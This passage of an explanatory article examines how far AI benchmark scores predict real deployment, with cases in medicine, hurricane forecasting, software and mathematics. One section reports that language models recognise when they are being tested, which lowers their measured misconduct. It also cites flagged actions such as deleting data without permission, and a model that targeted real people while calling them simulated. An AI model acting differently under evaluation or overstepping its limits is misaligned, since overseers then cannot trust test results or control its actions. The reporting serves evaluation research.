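Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an event always happens if the model gives it a probability below one half and never happens if the probability is higher. Retraining then switches the prediction between 0 and 1 forever. They also prove that retraining settles down if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means it has a single lowest point, so the theorem does not cover neural networks in general.

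Even when retraining settles down, the result may not be good for the people concerned. In another of the paper's examples, a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. To add numbers to the example, suppose 70% of a group would default at the standard interest rate, and each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the actual default rate. The bank predicts 70% and observes 74%. It retrains, predicts 74% and observes 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the model is perfectly calibrated because its prediction matches the outcome, but its predictions have raised the default rate by 5 percentage points.

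That prediction does not have the lowest performative risk either. Under squared error, the lowest risk comes from predicting about 83%, which pushes actual defaults to about 77%. This prediction is less well calibrated, but outcomes are easier to predict the further their probability is from 50%. Minimising performative risk here would mean causing more defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can also be calibrated to the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

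### Models that recognise a test

A language model can respond to clues in the surrounding text that a question is a test, such as an unusually tidy scenario. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Beatrice Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. An image classifier such as CheXNet, by contrast, gives the same answer to the same X-ray whether or not anyone is testing it.

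*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The best classifier for each model had an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their behaviour.

Other evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. For the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. GPT-6 Astra also received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

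The improvement might have come from models recognising that they were being tested, so OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model had shown signs of doing so. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that test awareness expressed in the models' written output does not explain the improvement, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

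Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly because of this, and partly because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misconduct it observed was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of test awareness.

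The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar difficulty in October 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight models on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's newer models acted outside their instructions much less often than its earlier Mythos 5, but they also recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training.

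### What recognition does to a score

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases it recognises as tests and 5% of all others. In real use it almost never suspects a test, so it breaks the rule about 5% of the time. If it recognises 40% of the test cases, testers will measure a rate of 3.4%. If a newer version recognises 90% of them, testers will measure 1.4%, even though it still breaks the rule about 5% of the time in real use.

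When a model reasons about how testers will grade it, OpenAI compares the test to a contaminated one, whose questions the model saw in training. In both cases the score may accurately measure performance on the test but poorly predict performance in deployment.

A test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in deployment. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may act carelessly because it expects no real harm. But that belief can be wrong. During the July 2026 incident that Järviniemi and colleagues investigated, Mythos 5 targeted real people while stating that they were part of the simulation. AISI therefore recommends treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says the situation is not real.

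Studies disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removed them, and this changed how often the model acted covertly. Such interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. Other work it cites found that the effect varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which statements about being tested had little effect on behaviour. There is strong evidence that recent models can often recognise tests, but nobody can yet say how much this changes a typical score.

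Most of this research concerns conduct, such as honesty and obeying limits, so it does not show whether a model diagnoses patients more accurately when it recognises a test. More realistic tests should reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not reliably when the simulations were realistic. A hospital could make its own test more realistic by using past records in the format the model will receive on the wards.

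## Where benchmark gains carried over into use

Some models that did well on tests have also done well in use, even though every assumption that links a test score to performance in deployment can fail. Defenders of benchmarks can also point out that models often keep their ranking on new data, so the higher-scoring model is usually the better choice. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from breast cancer screening, hurricane forecasting and mathematics, while the evidence from software is mixed.

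### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every screening mammogram, or breast X-ray. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with using a commercial model, Transpara 1.7.0, to assign each scan to one or two radiologists and highlight suspicious areas. The developers had trained and tested the model on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

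The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Jessie Gommers and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or double reading and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it.

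MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, tested whether the new system was worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it was not. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* makes the stronger claim that the model reduced later diagnoses, known as interval cancers, by 12%. But that compares only about 82 cancers with the model to 93 without it, and a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% fall in invasive interval cancers, which is based on even fewer cases.

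Other benefits are better established. The model cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and screening with it found 29% more cancers without a higher rate of false positives. According to epocrates, sensitivity was 73.8% without the model, and the other figures imply about 80% with it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and the trial did not show whether fewer women die.

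The trial is strong evidence that a model with good test results can help in practice, but much weaker evidence that a higher score would have helped more, because it tested only one version of one model. A radiologist still read every scan.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how it scores these forecasts after the season. The track error is the distance between the predicted position and the storm's actual position. To allow for storms that are easy to predict, the center also calculates skill:

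skill = 100 · (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the error of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms. If the baseline misses by 100 miles and the forecast by 28, the skill is 72%. The official Atlantic forecasts made two days ahead had that level of skill in 2025.

The 2025 season was the first in which the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its daily work. Google DeepMind's model, which learned from historical records instead of solving physical equations, slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Its lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6, across the Atlantic and Pacific, the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the center's. The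 official Atlantic forecasts missed by an average of 162 nautical miles at five days in 2025, so a 30% improvement would be about 49 nautical miles.

These scores avoid several problems with ordinary benchmarks. The model made its predictions before the storms happened, so the answers could not have been in its training data. It was also tested on the cases that forecasters needed help with. But because the test was nearly the same as deployment, the 2026 result provides little evidence about whether a score on a separate benchmark carries over to deployment.

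The model's advantage was also limited to storm tracks. On wind speed it was only about as accurate as the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models did best. The contrast was more extreme for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model. In 2025 it predicted tracks better than the centre's conventional physics-based model but showed essentially no skill on wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A town that chose it for its accuracy on tracks would have had no useful warning of how strong the wind would be.

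Average error also doesn't measure how consistent forecasts are, which matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average track error but swung back and forth. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the correct track sooner. The center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts.

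The National Weather Service advises people to follow the official forecast on the grounds that it is more skilful and consistent than any single model. The 2026 track figures contradict the claim about skill, at least for DeepMind's model, but Lowell supports the one about consistency. None of these figures show whether better forecasts led to better evacuations.

### Mathematics and company revenue

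In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that most people had expected too little, including Todd:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
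| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Shorter-range forecasts seem to have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, forecasters underestimated progress on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by 20 points.

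In mathematics, benchmark gains carried over to real research. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems, whose answers somebody already knows, and having new ideas. But in September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect such a result until about 2054.

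AI revenue is evidence of adoption and, if customers keep paying, of some usefulness, but it is poor evidence of dependability. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which generally did poorly in outside tests. A programmer may pay for an assistant that is often wrong if its mistakes are easy to fix. A company that charges by usage also earns money from failed attempts. Revenue would be better evidence of dependability if AI companies reported how much of it came from work that customers use without checking.

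Todd also notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. That could be because the models are less useful than their scores suggest, or because most of the economy takes years to reorganise around a new technology, and the figures don't show which.

### Patches that pass the tests

In software, researchers have compared benchmark success with the judgment of the people who would use the code. SWE-bench Verified counts a model's patch (a proposed change to a project's code) as correct if it passes automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a patch.

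*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so some of their rejections reflected differences in taste or standards.

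METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have accepted about half the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others did not fix the problem or broke other code.

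The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. METR also found some signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

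Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests may be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

### Faster coding and finished software

AI can write an acceptable patch without saving its user time. METR (2026) describes two trials in which developers listed tasks from their own projects and researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

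The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but does not speed up the others. If the developer submits only the other five, the trial will find no benefit, although AI would have saved a quarter of the total time. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than METR measured.

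A newer experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This is unusually direct evidence that a better model can make its users more productive. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and a computer could measure success by timing the program. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment does not show how much either model helped overall.

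Faster coding does not always produce more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms up to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code moved the delay from writing to checking, as reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

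Outsiders have a harder time telling how much AI speeds up work at the AI companies themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The newest models still fall short on some ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its own index of AI capabilities.

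### An analysis of 28 deployments

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) analysed 28 cases from education, software, health care and law, and concluded that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness is systematic. They describe three causes: a convenient measure may replace the real goal, a short test may miss long-term effects, and an average may hide harm to particular groups.

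One algorithm used the predicted cost of patients' care to decide who needed extra help. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically selected for extra help, instead of 17.7%. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

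However, the cases cannot show how common such failures are. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe their table as a list of systems that scored well on a benchmark and failed at what mattered, so it excludes successes by definition. Someone could fill a table with 28 failures whether 100 or 900 out of 1,000 deployments had gone badly.

Several of the 28 entries do not describe failed deployments either. One entry's claim that AI summaries harm learning is an inference from older research on memory. Another says that tutoring software helped students about as much as human tutors on the problems they practised, but that researchers rarely tested whether the learning carried over to other problems. The lack of tests does not show that the software failed. The entry on the Epic sepsis model says that external validation found high or reasonable performance, although the Michigan study it cites found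 an AUC of 0.63.

The paper is a useful catalogue of ways a good score can mislead, though its conclusion is more moderate than its list of cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking progress when little is at stake, but object to treating them as sufficient evidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The favourable cases have the same selection problem. The mammography, hurricane and mathematics examples are well known partly because AI did well in them. To estimate fairly how often benchmark gains carry over, someone would have to choose the deployments before knowing their results.

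### What the successes have in common

Four features might explain why benchmark gains carried over in some cases but not others: whether the test data resemble the deployment setting, how soon errors become apparent, whether people can easily check the output, and how much the result depends on the user.

| Use | Test data | Errors show | Cheap to check? | Depends on the user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
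| Hurricane tracks | Real forecasts | Within days | Yes, afterwards | A little | Good |
| Open mathematics problems | Similar problems | Once someone checks the proof | Yes, with a proof checker | A little | Good |
| Mammography | Other mammograms | Within about two years | No | Somewhat | Good |
| Software patches | Past problems from real projects | Within minutes or months | Partly | A lot | Mixed |
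| First Epic sepsis model | Patients at other hospitals | Within days | Partly, afterwards | A lot | Poor |
| Medical chatbots for the public | Exam questions and written cases | Often never | No | Almost entirely | Poor |

The clearest pattern is that benchmark gains carried over better where less depended on the user. A model's forecast of a hurricane's path can be accurate even if a forecaster misunderstands it, but a chatbot's correct diagnosis does not help a patient who ignores it. The health workers in Kenya and Nigeria also often failed to use advice well. In MASAI, the radiologists followed a fixed procedure and were already experts at the task, which left less room for this kind of failure.

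Realistic test data also seem to help, although the difference is less clear, and they are not enough if the scoring rule measures the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses problems from real projects, but its automatic tests leave out much of what maintainers care about.

How quickly errors become apparent does not fit the pattern well. Mammography succeeded even though a missed cancer may not appear for two years. Sepsis usually becomes obvious within days, but hospitals still adopted Epic's first sepsis model. Errors that appear quickly help only if somebody counts them. The National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of its own forecasts and of the models it uses, while most hospitals publish nothing comparable about their alerts.

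The European hurricane model is an even clearer exception, because it had the same advantages as DeepMind's model on all four features and still failed at predicting wind speed. But forecasters could compare every prediction with a real storm, so they found the problem within a season. In August 2026 the model's developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its original size when applied to the 2025 storms.

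Whether errors show up quickly and are easy to check may therefore be a better guide to how soon people will discover a failure than to whether a model will fail. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only six cases, whose results were already known. It would still matter to a hospital buying a pneumonia model. A patient whose pneumonia the model missed will often get worse within days, but the hospital will learn of the mistake only if the patient returns and somebody compares the new diagnosis with the original X-ray.

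## What evidence supports a decision to deploy

A hospital that is considering a pneumonia model can gather evidence in stages. The later stages test more of the premises between a benchmark score and dependable performance, but they cost more, and some of them expose patients to risk:

| Evidence | What it mainly tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Performance on more cases from the same source (premise 1) | Almost nothing |
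| External validation | Performance on the hospital's own cases (premise 2) | Labelling several hundred past cases |
| Silent trial | The same, with live data | Months of connecting systems and following up patients |
| Supervised pilot | Whether doctors receive and use the output (part of premise 6) | Staff time and some risk |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better (premise 6) | Often thousands of patients |
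| Monitoring | Whether results last (premise 7), and rare failures (premise 5) | Staff time for as long as the model is in use |

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, Rudzicz (2026) ranks similar kinds of evidence and observes that most public arguments treat the weakest kind as if it implied the strongest. Any such ranking is approximate, because the stages are used to answer different questions. Monitoring comes last in the table because it happens last, although a randomised trial is better evidence that a model helps.

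### Benchmark scores and external validation

Benchmarks take little effort to run, and a poor score is a good reason to reject a model, but a high score is weaker evidence for deploying one. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes knowledge tests such as MedQA as an early signal that reflects factual recall more than usefulness in practice.

Testing the model on the hospital's own past cases still takes fairly little work. If a radiologist needs five minutes per X-ray, labelling 500 takes about 42 hours. The hospital can use the same cases to compare models with equal scores, choose a threshold and check groups of patients separately. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a set of such checks on 99,492 hospital records of patients with diabetes. They found two problems that a single AUC would not have shown. The AUC differed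 by 0.262 between groups of patients, and changing the threshold altered the decision for up to 49.1% of patients.

A bad test result can also lead developers to fix the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised its AUC to 0.75. But tests on past records can't show whether a model will work with a hospital's live data or how doctors will respond to its output.

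### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see its output. Researchers later compare its predictions with what happened.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto revealed a serious fault in their model, which used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. In the silent trial, on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients, its AUC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney.

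The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. External validation could easily have missed this fault if somebody had already converted the archived images to the right format.

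Even the repaired model, which caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery, flagged 46% of those that didn't, so only about one flag in five was right.

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the predictions, which avoids the feedback that can make a useful alert look inaccurate. But it also means the trial provides no evidence about whether doctors would follow the alert or patients would benefit.

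Silent trials, which run a model on current patients' data without letting its output affect their care, pose minimal direct risk to patients. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, they usually qualify for a faster ethics review in the United States, although the reviewers must decide whether the system counts as a medical device. But there are no formal guidelines for running them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described how the model's output was checked against patients' actual conditions.

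### Supervised pilots

In a supervised pilot, a few doctors use the model while colleagues check the results. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts of this kind, with stopping criteria that the organisation sets in advance. A pilot can quickly reveal practical problems, such as the lack of dark rooms for retinal photographs in the Thai clinics.

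A pilot is usually too small to rule out rare harm. If a hospital pilots a system with 200 patients and sees no serious errors, it can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.5%. Without a comparison group, the hospital also can't show that patients do better than they would have otherwise.

Fewer recorded errors in diagnosis and treatment may not mean healthier patients either. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises the *State of Clinical AI* report by a research network at Stanford and Harvard. One study it covers found that an AI system at Penda Health in Kenya reduced diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients. The later randomised trial at Penda's clinics also found that written plans improved, but it found no clear reduction in treatment failure.

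### Randomised trials

A randomised trial tests all the steps from case to outcome together, so a clear benefit is good evidence for deployment even if nobody has measured each step separately, but a disappointing result doesn't show which step failed. Either result applies most directly to the hospitals and model version in the trial.

Good test scores have not guaranteed good trial results. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar) discusses a review of 65 randomised trials of AI tools. The tools had a median AUC of 0.83 in validation, but nearly 40% of the trials found no benefit over usual care. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reports more favourable results, with 70 of 86 trials (81%) positive on their main measure. But the main measure may be how much disease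 doctors detect rather than how patients fare, and most of these trials took place at a single centre. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish failures.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring is the only stage that can show whether a model keeps working. It also covers far more patients than most trials, so it may reveal failures too rare to appear earlier. But the hospital learns about harm after it has happened. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite an analysis of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States. About 6% had recalls, and nearly half of those recalls came within a year of clearance.

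Rudzicz recommends that hospitals decide before launch what would make them withdraw a model. Deciding in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. Researchers know little about whether hospitals do this. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, update and retire models in practice.

### Benchmarks as a way to choose candidates

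Three papers from 2026 disagree about how much of this evidence a benchmark can supply. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues take the strictest view in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They accept that benchmarks help researchers develop methods and find promising models, but argue that hospitals should never use a benchmark to justify deployment. Some models have topped benchmarks and then failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, and policies that reward developers for running them.

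An earlier version of the abstract contained the claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness". The final version instead claims that benchmarks cannot establish deployment readiness. This is easier to defend, because a score can be informative without being sufficient. For example, an AUC of 0.55 would be a strong reason to reject a pneumonia model, while an AUC of 0.95 would be a reason to test it further.

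The argument is strongest where the result depends on people. It is weaker for work that a computer can check completely, such as a formal proof, but Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to clinical AI.

### Writing down a benchmark's assumptions

Raman and colleagues want to keep benchmarks as the first stage of a longer process. They blame the gap between benchmark and deployment on unstated assumptions, and propose a document called a BenchmarkCard that lists them. The benchmark's makers fill in their part once. Anyone who wants to use a model then notes which answers hold in their own setting. For a chatbot that gives medical advice to the public, the card might look like this:

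| Question | Benchmark | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the cases? | Experienced doctors | Patients |
| Do the cases contain all the necessary facts? | Yes | Not always |
| How many messages are there? | One | Several |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The patient |
| What counts as success? | A correct answer | A good result for the patient |

The hospital would then collect some real conversations and test the model on them. If the model did much worse than on the benchmark, the developers would try to fix the problem. Next, the hospital would rank the assumptions about what people do with the advice, and test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials. Raman and colleagues argue that once the remaining losses are small enough, benchmark and deployment performance should be about equal and the hospital can safely deploy the model.

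That last step also requires good performance in deployment, because the gap between benchmark and deployment can be small when performance is poor in both. A model that chooses the right level of care for 56% of patients in both settings has no gap, but is wrong for the other 44%.

Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that all this testing would cost too much by saying that conversation records require only a few samples. But a small sample may be misleading. With 50 conversations and an accuracy of about 83%, the margin of error is around 10 percentage points, so a loss of five points could easily go unnoticed. Another objection is that the cards would record only what users already know. They reply that a hospital may well know that patients write differently from doctors, but not whether this matters more than having a conversation instead of a single message.

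Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. The cards would at least help a hospital choose the benchmark closest to its intended use, or see that none is close.

### Whether the evidence settles the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, start from the decision instead of the score. Let E(s) be the recorded evidence about a system s, and D(s) the right decision about it. The evidence is complete for that decision if there is a rule φ such that

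D(s) = φ(E(s))

for every system under consideration. If two systems have the same evidence but call for different decisions, no such rule exists.

For example, suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 X-rays of patients with pneumonia, 900 from fixed machines and 100 from portable ones. Two models each find 900 of the cases:

| Model | Found on fixed machines | Found on portable machines | Sensitivity |
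|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| B | 860 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 90% |

An intensive care unit that uses only portable machines will deploy a model if the model finds at least 80% of pneumonia cases on those machines. Setting aside sampling error, the unit should deploy A and reject B. The 90% figure alone can't support this decision, whatever is calculated from it. Each model's sensitivity on portable machines would be enough to decide.

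Some overall scores would be enough to decide on their own. A model that found 980 of the 1,000 cases would have found at least 80 of the 100 from portable machines, even if all 20 it missed were among them. A model that found fewer than 80 cases in total would certainly fail. Between these extremes, the overall score is not enough to decide. Whether a benchmark can justify deployment therefore depends on the decision and the score, which is a less absolute position than Zhang and colleagues'.

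Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on data from chemistry and materials science, but not on patients. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, they grouped compounds with identical results on seven tests and compared their results on an eighth. They report that in 97.9% of the groups, some compounds passed the eighth test and others failed.

That figure overstates the practical weakness of the evidence, because a single exception makes a group mixed. Predicting the most common result in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds. A more cautious rule decided 0.66% of cases immediately and ordered the eighth test for the rest. This cut the error rate to 0.027%, but was worth the expense only if a test cost less than about 1.2% of what a wrong decision would cost. A hospital may likewise prefer to accept a small remaining doubt when resolving it would take a large trial.

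### Trials of models that are already out of date

A common objection to requiring trials is that developers replace models faster than researchers can test them. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which covers 11,628 reports, found that the models tested in randomised trials had a median age of 21 months. Researchers move on to newer models, but this offsets only a little over half of the ageing that would otherwise occur.

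A trial of an older model still provides some evidence about a new one, because a better model doesn't necessarily change how patients describe their symptoms or whether doctors read alerts. But the new model may ask better questions or make different mistakes, so the size of the effect in the old trial doesn't reliably predict the size of the new model's effect.

A trial can test a service rather than a single model. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes trials in which the intervention includes the model, its users, the interface and the procedure for updates. Developers can then improve the model without invalidating the trial. However, the trial would measure the service's average effect, so good results from earlier months could hide a harmful update near the end. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial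 Intelligence* also warns that an update may reach patients before anyone has validated it. Running each new version silently before using it in care would reduce this risk.

Another response is to randomise patients continuously. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes platform trials, which keep running under a single protocol while researchers add new versions of a model and drop old ones. As results come in, researchers can assign more patients to the versions that seem to work best.

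Continuous randomisation saves the time needed to set up a new trial for every version, but each version still needs enough patients. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.6% requires 17,300 patients. At the Kenyan trial's pace of roughly 3,000 patients a month, that would take nearly six months for a single version, even if it received every patient. Continuous randomisation works best when outcomes appear quickly. In breast screening, where interval cancers may take two years to appear, most results would arrive too late to guide the next assignment.

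Researchers testing a new model can sometimes reuse patient data from an earlier model's trial. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes doing so where the two models give the same output. If both would have flagged a patient, that patient's care and outcome in the old trial can also count as evidence about the new model. If the models agree on 80% of patients, researchers mainly need new data on the other 20%. The method works better for models that sort patients into risk groups than for chatbots, whose answers rarely match exactly. It also requires that treatment has not changed much since the old trial.

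### How many trials there are

The most comprehensive count for language models comes from Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. They found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025:

| Kind of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 |
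| Real patient data | 1,048 |
| Prospective randomised trials among those with real patient data | 19 |

Randomised trials made up 0.4% of all the studies and 1.8% of those with real patient data. At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30. A language model helped with the review, so some studies may be misclassified, but this is very unlikely to change the overall findings. The count ends too early to include the Kenyan trial.

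According to Handler, the *State of Clinical AI* report cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which only 5% used real patient data, compared with 23% in Chen and colleagues' count. The two reviews covered different sets of studies and may have defined patient data differently. The report found the most consistent benefits in predicting risk from very large datasets and in supporting doctors rather than replacing them. For example, a model using wearable sensor data predicted patients' deterioration 8 to 24 hours before standard hospital alerts. An earlier warning gives doctors more time, but it is not evidence that more patients survived.

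Evidence about authorised medical devices is also thin. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials, four of which were retrospective. Three of the 34 had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial.

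These numbers are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's own pages, so they could have missed trials that independent researchers ran later. Manufacturers may also have unpublished studies, but a hospital can't base its decision on evidence it has no way to find.

### What regulators require

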